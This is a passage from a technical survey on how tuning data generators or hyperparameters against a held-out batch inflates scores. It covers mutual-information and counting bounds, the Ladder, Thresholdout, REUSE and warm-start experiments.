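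Suppose the real labels follow some linear rule plus random noise with variance 1, so that no model can have an expected squared error below 1 on new examples. For a least-squares fit to n examples, the expected errors are

on the batch: 1 − d/n,

on new examples: 1 + d/(n − d − 1),

where the second formula assumes normally distributed inputs. The noise in the batch consists of n independent components, and d adjustable weights can cancel d of them. Cancelling the noise distorts the weights, which raises the error on everything outside the batch.

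With 100 examples and 50 weights, the expected error is 0.5 on the batch and about 2.0 on new data. A perfect model would have an expected error of 1.0, so the learner looks better than perfect on the batch even though its error on new data is about twice as high as a perfect model's. With 1,000 examples and the same 50 weights, the two errors are 0.95 and 1.05, a gap many teams could accept. When there are at least as many weights as examples, as is normal for neural networks, the outer loop can usually reduce the batch error to zero.

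These figures assume that the outer loop runs until the batch error can fall no further. Stopping earlier reduces the inflation, and several papers analyse by how much for hyperparameter tuning, which has the same two loops. In *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021) bound the expected gap between validation error and error on new data in terms of stability, meaning how little the result changes when one example is replaced. They also prove that regularization, which penalises extreme settings, reduces overfitting when applied in both loops. A bound in *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) rises with the number of inner and outer steps and falls as the validation set grows. The experiments in *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic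 Bilevel Optimization* (2026) assume that validation and test examples come from one distribution but that the training data may come from another, an assumption that also suits generated data.

Generated text gives less direct control over a learner than these artificial points do, but it can still set weights with surprising precision. Thrush and colleagues tuned their generator of Wikipedia paraphrases so that training GPT-2, an older language model, on its output changed a 21-by-21 patch of weights in a chosen pattern. Plotting which weights rose and which fell produced a QR code. This was not leakage, because the target had nothing to do with held-out data, but it suggests that ordinary-looking text can pass detailed information from an outer loop to a learner.

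### An upper limit from information

A single theorem covers picking, voting and hypergradients alike. It relates the gap to mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a selection batch S and a trained learner W,

I(S; W) = E[ln( p(S, W) / (p(S) · p(W)) )].

The ratio is the probability of this batch and this learner occurring together, divided by what that probability would be if the two were independent. If they are independent, the ratio is always 1 and the information is zero. Natural logarithms give the information in nats, and one bit, the information in a fair coin flip, is 0.693 nats.

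Russo and Zou proved the result for an analyst who selects one of a finite number of estimates. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended it to infinite sets of possible learners. For independent examples and losses between 0 and 1,

expected gap ≤ √(I/(2n)).

The proof compares the learner's score on its own selection batch with its score on an unrelated one. On an unrelated batch the expected gap is zero, and large gaps are rare: for any positive number λ, the expected value of e^(λ · gap) is at most e^(λ²/(8n)). A standard inequality limits how far the average can rise when the unrelated batch is replaced by the learner's own:

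λ · (expected gap) ≤ I + λ²/(8n).

Dividing by λ and choosing the best value, λ = √(8nI), gives the theorem.

The information that a real learner contains about the held-out batch is hard to measure, but by the data-processing inequality it can't exceed the information in the answers that the outer loop received. Anyone who had those answers and the random numbers from the run could generate the data and train the learner without the batch, so those steps add no information about it. The limit holds however complicated the generator is, provided that the answers are the only contact with the batch. If somebody reads the examples that the learner got wrong, or uses the batch to decide when to stop training, that raises the limit.

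Suppose an outer loop receives the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about a batch of 5,000 examples, such as whether the latest dataset gave a lower error than the previous one. The answers contain at most 100 bits, or 69.3 nats. The expected gap between the score on the batch and the true score is then at most √(69.3/10,000), about 8.3 percentage points.

This is an upper limit, and the actual inflation can be smaller. With coin-flip labels, an analyst could use the 100 questions to learn the labels of 100 examples. The learner could then get those 100 right and guess the rest, which would inflate its score by only one point. An analyst who instead asked whether each of 100 random classifiers scored above 50%, and combined them using the vote described earlier, would inflate the score by about 4.5 points. If the answers were always "yes", they would carry no information and the gap would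 be zero.

The theorem also bounds the average gap over possible batches, while a team has only one batch. Xu and Raginsky give a separate guarantee for single batches, but it requires far more examples. With the same 100 bits of feedback, keeping the gap within 10 points for 95% of batches takes about 278,000. For answers this short, the description-length argument of Dwork and colleagues, which counts the possible sequences of answers, requires far fewer.

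When feedback is detailed, the limit on the gap is too high to be useful. At about nine bits per score, 100 adaptive scores on 500 examples can carry about 900 bits, which gives a limit of 79 points. But a learner with a true accuracy of 80% cannot have a gap of more than 20 points. Hypergradients raise the limit further because they consist of many numbers with many digits each. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) explains that the information is infinite when the data are continuous and fully determine a continuous set of weights. The regression example is such a case, although its actual gap is finite.

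*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) derives a tighter limit by using the information that the learner's output contains about each example separately. This helps because a whole batch can determine a quantity exactly even when the quantity depends only weakly on any one member. For instance, the average of 100 measurements is a poor guide to any one of them.

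### Generators with few adjustable parameters

A team that needs detailed feedback can still limit the leak by restricting what the outer loop can change. Suppose a generator has five settings with 100 possible values each. There are 100⁵ combinations, so the final choice carries at most ln(100⁵), or 23 nats, of information about the batch. The expected gap is at most 4.8 points for a batch of 5,000 and 15 points for a batch of 500, even if the outer loop queried the batch a million times or used hypergradients to find the best combination.

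This argument requires the learner to be trained from scratch on data generated from the final settings with new random numbers. A warm-started learner is also influenced by the earlier settings, and the full sequence of settings can hold far more information than the final ones alone. The team must also keep the first random seed it draws, because choosing the best of several seeds by their error on the batch is another selection.

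Suppose the generator in the regression example had only five adjustable parameters, each moving the 50 weights in a fixed direction. With 100 examples, the expected errors would be 0.95 on the batch and 1.05 on new data, provided some combination of the parameters produces the right weights. If none does, the restriction still narrows the gap between the two errors, but it leaves the learner with extra error that tuning cannot remove.

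PAC-Bayes bounds are a more flexible version of the same idea. The analyst fixes a probability distribution over the possible settings before seeing the data, and the bound includes a penalty that grows with the distance between that distribution and the one chosen afterwards. A generator may then have many parameters, if the selection batch does not move them far. *Efficient hyperparameter optimization by way of PAC-Bayes bound minimization* (2020) derives such a bound for an outer loop. The bound covers both the loss of performance on new validation data and the variation from using a different training set. According to the paper, these problems were rare before scalable methods made it feasible to tune many hyperparameters.

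Not every bound for a two-loop method covers the outer loop. Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, present BOOST, which trains language models on a mixture of real and generated conversations. A small additional model, the reweighting head, gives each conversation a weight, and the outer loop adjusts this model to lower the loss on a real validation set. Their PAC-Bayes theorem concerns the number of turns that the trained model needs to finish a task. With probability at least 1 − δ,

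expected turns on new tasks ≤ weighted average turns on the training tasks + C · H · √((KL + ln(2/δ))/n_eff) + task shift.

Here H is the maximum number of turns, C is a constant, and KL measures how far training has moved the language model from its pretrained state. The task shift is the largest effect that the difference between the weighted training tasks and the target tasks could have. The effective sample size n_eff is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 100 equally weighted conversations it is 100, but if one conversation has half the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally, it drops to about 4. The theorem therefore shows a drawback of concentrating weight on a few conversations that seem especially useful.

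The theorem holds for weights fixed in advance, but BOOST obtains its weights by repeatedly using the validation set. The penalty includes the language model's movement but not the reweighting head's, so the theorem does not bound the optimism gap on the validation set. A bound on that gap would also have to cover the language model, because one phase of BOOST's algorithm trains the model directly on the validation loss. Verma and colleagues avoid the problem in their reported results by scoring the trained models on separate tasks.

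Their comparisons also suggest that a simpler outer loop might lower scores. They tested ScaleBiO, an earlier method that used the same validation data but learned only two weights, one for all the real conversations and one for all the generated ones. With two weights, it had much less room to fit chance features of the validation set. But it scored below BOOST in five of six comparisons, including 0.35 against 0.40 on an online-shopping task and 2.80 against 3.46 on a guessing game.

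## Mathematical guarantees for reusing held-out data

Restricting the generator limits the leak but can reduce accuracy. A team can instead leave the generator free and restrict the information the outer loop receives about the held-out examples. Several methods do this with a proven limit on the error, but some need a lot of real data, and others return too little information for many outer loops to run on.

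### A fresh batch for every query

The simplest safe method is to label a new batch of real examples each time the outer loop needs a score, and to score the learner on that batch only once. The learner can't depend on examples that nobody had collected yet, so adaptive choices don't bias the score.

Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development*, work out what this costs. Suppose a team wants T accuracy scores, all within h of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. Each batch needs

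n = ln(2T/δ) / (2h²)

examples, and the whole search needs T times as many. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to stray from its expected value. The T inside the logarithm appears because the T scores share the permitted chance of failure. For 100 steps, an error of 2 points and 95% confidence, each step takes 10,368 examples and the search takes 1.04 million.

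If the team had written down all 100 candidates before scoring any of them, a single batch of 10,368 examples would have been enough. Choosing candidates adaptively therefore takes 100 times as much held-out data in this case.

A team can use far fewer held-out examples by working in rounds. It needs a new batch only when a choice depends on earlier results, so it could generate 20 datasets, score all 20 on one batch, and then plan the next 20. Five such rounds would score 100 datasets using 51,840 held-out examples in total. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) points out that anyone who knows the number of rounds can calculate an upper limit on the error before the analysis starts. The system that Hubis and colleagues built gives developers each used batch for their own use, and a team that generates data could add it to the selection batch.

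Some current methods still rely on fresh data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) presents a rule for deciding when an AI agent may adopt changes it has written for itself. The rule is valid only if the agent freezes each change before anyone collects the sample that will test it.

### Counting the possible answers

Reusing a batch is safe if the answers from it could have taken only a few different forms. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state this as a theorem, which they credit to Dwork's group. Suppose the outer loop can receive at most N different sequences of answers, and the list of possible sequences is fixed before anyone sees the batch. Once the random seeds and all other data are also fixed, each sequence leads to exactly one learner. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these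 N learners has a score within

√( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

of its true accuracy. The proof treats an adaptive search as a very long list of candidates written down in advance. It makes no difference how the outer loop uses the answers, so the theorem also covers a team that pools its best datasets and retrains.

For 100 yes-or-no answers about 5,000 examples, N is 2¹⁰⁰, and the counting theorem limits the gap to 8.5 points for 95% of individual batches. The mutual-information theorem gave a limit of 8.3 points for the same case, but only for the average gap over many possible batches.

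Hubis and colleagues use this argument in their system, ease.ml/meter. Developers have full access to one real dataset, while the system hides a second. The system compares each new model's scores on the two datasets and reports only which of several bands the difference falls into, such as 0 to 5 points. With five bands and 100 steps, 5¹⁰⁰ sequences of reports are possible, and the hidden set needs about 206,000 examples to keep its own error within 2 points. A second version reports only the worst band reached so far. The reported band can never improve, so far fewer sequences are possible, and about 27,600 examples are enough.

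This arrangement suits data generation because the outer loop can use the visible dataset in any way. It can take hypergradients from the selection batch while the meter protects the tuning set, the real examples used to decide when to stop. A widening gap between the two scores is a sign that the team is fitting chance features of the selection batch. The hidden set must still be large, and nobody may look at its examples.

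### Reporting only improvements

An outer loop that keeps the best dataset found so far doesn't need exact scores for the datasets that fail to beat it. Blum and Hardt used this observation to design the Ladder, a method for running public rankings in prediction contests. The Ladder stores the lowest loss so far and computes each new model's loss on the held-out batch. If the new loss is lower by more than a fixed margin η, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it publishes the old record again, and the competitor learns only that the new model was not clearly better.

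A loss between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times. Most answers therefore repeat the previous one, which keeps the number of possible sequences small. Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions the published record is, with high probability, within the order of

(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3)

of the true loss of the best model submitted. Exact scores allow errors of order √(k/n), which grow much faster with k. No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(ln k/n), even when all the models are fixed in advance.

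The cube root makes the guarantee weak for batches of moderate size. For 100 submissions and 5,000 examples, Blum and Hardt's inequality allows an error of about 19 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. The method did much better in their tests, which used a version that sets its own margin. In that version, a new model had to beat the record by one standard error of the difference between the two models. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic, since adaptive choices break its assumptions. Under a version of the voting attack adapted to the Ladder, the inflation was no larger than one would expect from picking the best of the same number of random guesses. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo contest, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as exact scores.

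Bertran and colleagues remove the score as well. Their version answers each query with one bit, which records whether the new model beat the best so far. Let T be the maximum number of queries. The model that makes the j-th improvement depends only on which queries produced the first j improvements, and the first query always produces one. There are therefore

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

possible histories, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 5,000 examples, 50 queries and at most seven improvements, the 95% interval extends 2.4 points either side of the score for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh. These intervals hold for all seven at once. A tighter formula for right-or-wrong scores can make them up to about half as wide. For the team with 500 examples, the standard formula gives 7.5 to 14.9 points.

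The team can publish the winner's score with its interval once the search is over. If the team resumes the search after seeing that score, the count of possible histories is no longer valid.

The table gives the number of real examples needed for 100 steps, an error of 2 points and 95% confidence.

| Use of the held-out examples | Real examples needed |
|---|---|
| One batch, all 100 candidates fixed in advance | 10,368 |
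| One-bit Ladder, at most seven improvements | about 33,100 |
| Five-band meter, worst reading so far | about 27,600 |
| New batch for each of five rounds | 51,840 |
| Five-band meter, new reading at every step | about 206,000 |
| New batch for each step | 1,036,800 |

Of the methods in the table, fresh batches give a usable score for every candidate, while the one-bit Ladder certifies only the models that beat the previous best score.

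*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) analyses a similar rule for scientists who test hypotheses on held-out data. The scientist learns only whether each hypothesis passed, and stops after k have passed. If each test has a false-positive probability of at most p, the probability of any false pass in s attempts is at most sᵏ · p. Suppose a team tries up to 1,000 generated datasets and passes a learner if its score beats a fixed target by 2 points. To keep the chance of wrongly passing a learner that misses the target below 5%, the team needs about 12,400 held-out examples if it stops at the first pass and 29,600 if it stops at the third. Failures add little to the number of examples needed, because a long run of them reveals little about the batch. This suits data generation, where most new datasets will bring no improvement.

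A search that alters the best dataset so far and keeps the changes that help can use one-bit answers directly. In trials with AI agents, such answers did little harm to the search. Other outer loops would need changes. For example, the REINFORCE update in Meta-Sim multiplies each step by the difference between the latest score and a moving average of past scores. With the Ladder's answers, that difference would be close to zero in most rounds, so the generator would hardly learn.

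*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one competitor holds M accounts, the Ladder needs on the order of M/h³ examples to keep its error within h. A team that runs M generators in parallel against one batch and shares the answers between them faces much the same requirement. Runs that never exchange answers need fewer examples. Hubis and colleagues calculate that two separate runs of 50 steps with the five-band meter need about 106,000 examples, roughly half as many as a single run of 100. If the team then merges data from both runs, this reduction no longer applies, because the final learner depends on both sets of answers.

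### Accepting only real improvements

A new best score on the held-out batch may be luck, even if the model's true accuracy lies within the stated interval. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) aim for a stronger guarantee. Their method, REUSE, selects which changes a self-improving AI system keeps, and with high probability every change it accepts is a true improvement.

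In each round, a proposer submits K candidates, and REUSE compares each one with the current system on the same fixed set of tasks. If the tasks are pass-or-fail, it counts only the tasks on which the two systems get different results. A candidate that is no better than the current system wins each counted task with probability at most one half. The p-value is therefore the probability that a fair coin, flipped once for each counted task, lands heads at least as many times as the candidate won. If several candidates pass the test, REUSE accepts the one with the largest measured gain. The proposer receives no scores and learns only which candidate, if any, was accepted.

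How small the p-value must be depends on how many histories could have led to the comparison. Suppose REUSE has accepted p changes before round t. Those acceptances could have fallen in C(t − 1, p) different sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. For an overall error level α, the permitted error for one comparison is

α / [ t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1) ].

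These amounts sum to at most α over all rounds, histories and candidates. The coin-flip test uses part of each amount, and a lower bound on the size of the improvement uses the rest.

The theorem has two assumptions:

1. The evaluation set is an independent random sample from the target distribution, unrelated to the starting system, the development data and the proposer's random numbers.
2. The evaluation set influences later candidates only through the acceptance decisions.

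Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change improves population performance and the total improvement since the start is at least the sum of the lower limits.

The test becomes much stricter as the search goes on. Suppose a team tests eight candidates per round on 500 examples, with α = 0.05 and the permitted error split evenly, and a candidate differs from the current learner on 50 of those examples. In the first round, the candidate must win 37 of the 50. In round 50, after three acceptances, it must win all 50. With 5,000 examples and the same rate of disagreement, a lead of about 3.5 percentage points is enough in round 50. REUSE is therefore nearly useless for small batches late in a search, although it wouldn't give false assurance. Sun and colleagues prove that a similar increase in strictness is unavoidable for one class of threshold rules.

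They also fault earlier methods, including that of Bertran and colleagues, for ignoring the information that acceptance decisions reveal. This criticism doesn't seem to fit the one-bit Ladder, whose intervals come from counting those decisions. The Ladder's intervals apply to the accuracy of each record-setting model, while REUSE's guarantee applies to each step from one model to the next.

Both assumptions can fail when a language model generates the training data. The first fails if the evaluation examples were in that model's training data, because the starting system is then not independent of them. The second fails if someone reads the examples that the learner got wrong, or if the outer loop takes a hypergradient from the evaluation set. However, the proposer may use separate development data without restriction. A team could therefore optimise the generator on the selection batch and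 use REUSE on a separate tuning set to decide whether to keep the result.

### Differential privacy and Thresholdout

Some outer loops need a number in return for every query. They can use differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group of people without revealing much about any one of them. Take two batches, S and S′, that differ in a single example. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

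P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ O].

When ε is small, replacing any one example hardly changes the probabilities of the answers. The answers then can't reveal much about the chance features of individual examples, which an outer loop overfits to. Dwork and colleagues showed that if all the answers together are ε-differentially private, the probability that the final learner's score on the batch exceeds its true accuracy by ε or more is at most 3·e^(−ε²n).

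Two further properties make the technique suitable for long searches. Anything computed only from private answers is at least as private as the answers, so the generator and the learner can process them in any way. The total privacy loss can be bounded using the losses from individual answers, even when each query depends on earlier answers.

The usual way to make a score private is to add random noise. Replacing one of n examples changes an accuracy by at most 1/n, so adding noise from a Laplace distribution of scale b makes the answer private with ε = 1/(bn). For 100 answers with a noise scale of 1 point and a total ε of 0.02, the team needs 500,000 examples, about half as many as it would need with fresh batches. However, the noise in each answer adds to the 2-point error.

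Reusing held-out data saves more examples as the search gets longer. If the privacy definition allows a tiny extra probability of failure, the total privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers. According to *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024), Gaussian noise allows k adaptive answers with error h from on the order of √k/h² examples. Quadrupling the number of answers therefore only doubles the data needed for the same error, whereas using fresh batches would at least quadruple it.

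Dwork and colleagues save more with Thresholdout, which uses the held-out data sparingly. It needs a real training set, a held-out set, a threshold such as 4 points, and a budget. For each query it takes the following steps:

1. It calculates the score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It adds noise to the threshold and checks whether the two scores differ by more than the result.
3. If they don't, it returns the training score. The analyst learns little about the held-out set except that the two scores are close.
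4. If they do, it returns the held-out score with noise added, draws new noise for the threshold and reduces the budget by one.

Thresholdout stops answering queries when its budget reaches zero. Only queries that expose overfitting to the training set use up the budget, and the total number of queries can be exponential in the size of the held-out set.

Dwork and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label of −1 or 1, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign in both. The classifier then took a simple vote of up to 500 of these attributes, chosen for the strongest training correlations. With ordinary reuse of the held-out set, the voting effect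 appeared again, this time with attributes in place of classifiers. The 500-attribute classifier averaged over 63% accuracy on the held-out set across 100 runs, but about 50% on fresh data.

With Thresholdout set to a threshold of 4 points, the classifier essentially stopped overfitting to the held-out set. The reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to 4 points, because the method returns the training score whenever the training and held-out scores differ by less than the threshold. In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation and bootstrapping, two common ways of resampling a dataset, would not have solved the problem.

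The settings in these simulations were much looser than the proof requires. For 100 queries, an error of 2 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 35 million examples even with the smallest budget, over 30 times as many as fresh batches would need. The theorem becomes useful only for very long searches. A million queries would need about 70 million examples, compared with 22 billion for fresh batches. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants in the proof are not meant for direct use, so a team that chooses its own settings relies more on the simulations than on the theorem.

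Thresholdout also assumes that there is a real training set to compare with the held-out one. If all the training data are artificial, the team has to set aside a second real dataset. The theorem would allow a comparison with accuracy on artificial records, but the prostate-cancer example showed that accuracy on artificial and real records can differ widely, and every large difference would use part of the budget. The selection batch can serve as the second real dataset, with Thresholdout protecting the tuning set. But an outer loop that fits the selection batch closely will soon create a lasting gap between accuracy on the two sets. Every check after that uses part of the budget, so the team should check only occasionally.

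### Hypergradients and other detailed feedback

A hypergradient contains a separate number for every adjustable parameter of the generator, which is more detail than either the Ladder or Thresholdout returns. The selection-batch loss is an average over examples, so its hypergradient is an average of one contribution per example. To apply differential privacy, a team can clip these contributions, shortening any that exceed a fixed length, and then add random noise to the average. After clipping, replacing one example moves the average only slightly, so the noise can hide the change.

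The noise is harder to tolerate when the generator has many parameters. Suppose the team clips each contribution to length 1 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number. The noise vector has a typical length of about 0.02 for a generator with five parameters and about 10 for one with a million, which is ten times the maximum length of the clipped hypergradient. Averaging over many rounds removes some of the noise, but every round adds to the privacy loss.

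*Making Progress Based on False Discoveries* (2022) analyses a closely related problem, in which each round releases a vector of averages instead of a single one. If each vector has more than about 1/h² entries, any method needs at least on the order of √T/h² examples to answer most of the entries to within an error of h in most of T rounds. For 100 rounds and an error of 2 percentage points (h = 0.02), √T/h² is 25,000, which has to be multiplied by an unknown constant to give the minimum number of examples.

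A generator with few settings avoids the problem, because the counting theorem then applies to the settings. For the earlier generator with five settings and 10¹⁰ combinations, with 95% confidence, every combination's score is within 5.2 percentage points of its true accuracy if the held-out batch has 5,000 examples, or within 16.3 points if it has 500. This again requires a random seed fixed in advance and a cold start for the final learner.

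Many generators use a small random sample of the selection batch in each round, which also reduces the leak. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2023) proves that if each query uses a small random subsample, the number of examples needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, even without added noise. The guarantee depends on the subsample's size and how many different answers a query can return. It therefore suits coarse answers, such as whether the learner got one randomly chosen example right, much better than it suits hypergradients.

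### How many queries any method can answer

No method can entirely remove the need for extra data when queries are chosen adaptively. The known limits concern statistical queries, which are requests for the population average of a quantity that can be calculated for each example. A learner's accuracy is one such average. If all the queries are fixed in advance, n examples are enough to answer a number of queries almost exponential in n.

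Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved the first computational limit for adaptive queries, showing that no efficient method with n examples can accurately answer slightly more than n³ queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered this limit to the order of n². Their result holds even when an answer counts as accurate if it is within 0.99 of the truth. This is a very weak standard, since the true answers lie between −1 and 1 and a constant answer of 0 is always within 1. For any fixed fraction above one half, no efficient method can guarantee at least a 50% chance of answering that fraction of the queries accurately.

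The theorem applies to efficient methods, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of examples, the dimension of the data and the size of the query. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This assumption is standard in cryptography. The data must also have enough dimensions that the number of possible examples grows faster than any polynomial in n. The analyst is an adversary who knows the true distribution but not which examples are in the batch. When the dimension is of order n², the same limit applies even to methods with unlimited computing power, without the cryptographic assumption.

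In the proof, every possible example contains its own secret key. The analyst encrypts the queries so that a method can decrypt a query's value only for the examples in its batch. Each accurate answer reveals a little about which examples are in the batch. The analyst gradually identifies them and excludes them from later queries, until the batch no longer represents the population and the answers become inaccurate.

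Methods that add noise can answer about n² queries, so the limit is close to exact. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) describes this limit as relatively well understood for independent examples and a constant error. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the noise is essential, because an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any method without randomness fail after roughly n queries. Rounding the scores, for instance, can't protect a batch against such an analyst if the outer loop needs an accurate answer to every query.

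The Ladder and REUSE avoid these limits because the Ladder reports only the best loss so far and REUSE only determines what to accept. A long generation run that needs only the best candidate can therefore, in principle, continue far beyond n² queries, though REUSE's threshold keeps rising. The limits apply in full to a run that needs an accurate number for every candidate.

The 120-round experiment of Thrush and colleagues used 122,880 rewards, far more than the 2,320 or so real passages behind them but well below 2,320², or about 5.4 million. If each reward were a clipped average over the passages, the Gaussian-noise formula would put the error of a single private reward at around 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring constants. Much of this noise might cancel out over thousands of texts, but individual rewards would be nearly useless. The experiment did not need this protection, because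 Thrush and colleagues measured the final result on other passages.

An ordinary outer loop also differs from the adversary in the proof because it has no access to the true distribution and isn't designed to identify the examples in its batch. But it does search for anything that lowers the error on those examples, including their chance features, so a team can't count on it to behave like a careful researcher who checks a score now and then. The theorems don't establish how much a typical generator overfits, which can only be determined by measuring error on real examples outside the selection batch.

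## Experiments that trace held-out information into the trained model

A score can be too optimistic only if information about the selection batch reaches the learner. Several experiments trace that information, but most measure only whether it arrives, not the optimism gap.

### Warm starts and cold starts

Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, tried to compress 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST into a single artificial image. The outer loop had access to the real digits and adjusted the image's 784 pixels and its soft label, a set of ten numbers that can describe an image as, for example, mostly a "3" and partly an "8". The inner loop had no access to the real digits and trained a linear classifier on the artificial image alone.

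Vicol and colleagues ran the inner loop both with a cold start, which takes thousands of training steps after every change to the image, and with a warm start, which often takes fewer than ten. Many large studies of hyperparameter tuning and data augmentation use warm starts. As a check, they also trained a new classifier from scratch on the image from the warm-started run.

The table shows accuracy on the real data that guided the outer loop. Every dataset has ten classes, so random guessing would give about 10%.

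| Real data | Artificial images | Warm start | Cold start | New classifier, trained on the warm-start images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1 | 90.8% | 30.7% | 12.9% |
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 97.5% | 89.1% | 17.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 1 | 88.2% | 33.2% | 7.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 94.2% | 83.0% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 1 | 50.3% | 17.6% | 10.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 10 | 59.8% | 46.9% | 8.9% |

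The warm-started classifier recognised nine out of ten digits after training on one artificial image at a time. A new classifier learned almost nothing from the final version of that image, so the first classifier must have learned nearly everything from earlier versions.

For example, suppose a learner predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. The artificial data are a single point, initially at x = (1, 0) with label 5. Training sets w₁ to 5 and leaves w₂ at 0, because w₂ doesn't affect the prediction for this point. The outer loop then moves the point to (0, 1) and changes its label to 7, so training sets w₂ to 7 and leaves w₁ at 5. The warm-started learner ends with weights (5, 7), while a new learner trained only on the final point ends with (0, 7). The outer loop in the earlier regression example needed d artificial points to control d weights, but with a warm start,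 one point that moves d times is enough.

Vicol and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with a neural network. Their real data form two concentric rings, one per class, and their artificial data are two points, also one per class. Two fixed points can't describe a circular boundary. A network trained from scratch on the final pair of points separated the rings badly, and none of the earlier pairs was good enough either. During the warm-started run, however, the two points moved along the boundary between the rings, and the network fitted their whole path. Its loss on the real data was nearly as low as that of a network trained directly on the real data.

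This kind of memory requires a learner that can fit the current artificial data with many different sets of weights. Training then moves the weights to a nearby solution and leaves much of their earlier state intact. If only one set of weights fits best, and each inner loop runs until it reaches that set, the starting point makes no difference, and Vicol and colleagues prove that the two procedures are equivalent. This is unusual for neural networks, which tend to have far more weights than a small dataset can determine.

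The soft label in the MNIST experiment behaved as this explanation predicts. In the cold-started run, the label soon settled on a mixture of three digits, which is consistent with an accuracy of about 30%. In the warm-started run, the label kept changing, so the classifier trained on different digits at different times.

The 90.8% is accuracy on the same 10,000 digits that guided the outer loop. The comparison includes no new digits, so none of these figures measures an optimism gap. The classifier may well have been good at recognising new digits, as a classifier trained directly on 10,000 digits would be. The experiment shows that a learner can pick up most of what can be learned from a held-out batch without training on any of it. This presumably includes some of the batch's chance features.

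A second experiment, closer to ordinary data generation, used a small network to transform 50 real training examples before the classifier trained on them. The outer loop tuned this network on a validation set. On MNIST, validation accuracy was 92.8% with a warm start, 84.9% with a cold start and 9.2% for a new classifier trained with the final transformation. Vicol and colleagues warn that a warm start can lead researchers to overestimate performance even when the outer loop adjusts only a few settings, though they did not measure by how much.

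Retraining doesn't always cause such a collapse. A new detector trained on the finished Meta-Sim images did about as well as the one trained while the images were changing. Vicol and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Luketina and colleagues, in which retraining from scratch gave better results than keeping the original model. That study tuned weight penalties and the amount of added noise, so its outer loop did not change the content of the training data. When the final dataset is large, earlier versions of it probably add less to what the model learns.

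A follow-up, *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (Ramzi, Ablin and colleagues, 2023), found that the result of an outer loop can also depend on how long the inner loop runs. For a linear version of the two-loop problem with a squared-error loss, Ramzi and colleagues proved that if the outer loop has enough adjustable parameters, changing the number of inner steps afterwards cannot lower the outer loss, because the outer loop has already minimised it for the original number. In experiments, they found this pattern in deep equilibrium networks, whose output is the solution of an equation, but much less of it in meta-learning, where one set of parameters has to serve many tasks. They did not generate training data, and their theorem does not cover performance on new examples. Still, their work suggests that generated data can become fitted to one training recipe, even with a cold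 start.

### Fifty images and fifty million settings

Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, tested how closely they could fit a network to a held-out batch using hypergradients. They took 50 training images and 50 validation images from CIFAR-10. The outer loop left the training images unchanged and adjusted weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero during training. Each weight had its own penalty, so the image classifier AlexNet had more than 50 million adjustable penalties, or about a million for each validation image.

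The tuned networks classified all the training and validation images correctly. Lorraine and colleagues report that test accuracy was "significantly lower", but show it only in a chart. They got a similar result with a language model that had 13.3 million weights and as many penalties. Its loss on ten validation sequences fell almost to zero. These experiments were deliberate attempts to overfit. They show that a model can score perfectly on a selection batch without training on it, but not that such overfitting is common.

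The same paper has two experiments with much more data, and both report scores on the selection batch and on a test set.

| Model and measure | Settings tuned | Selection batch | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, accuracy | none | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| Image classifier, accuracy | 6,659 | 95.1% | 94.6% |
| Language model, perplexity | none | 75.72 | 71.91 |
| Language model, perplexity | 7 | 69.22 | 66.40 |
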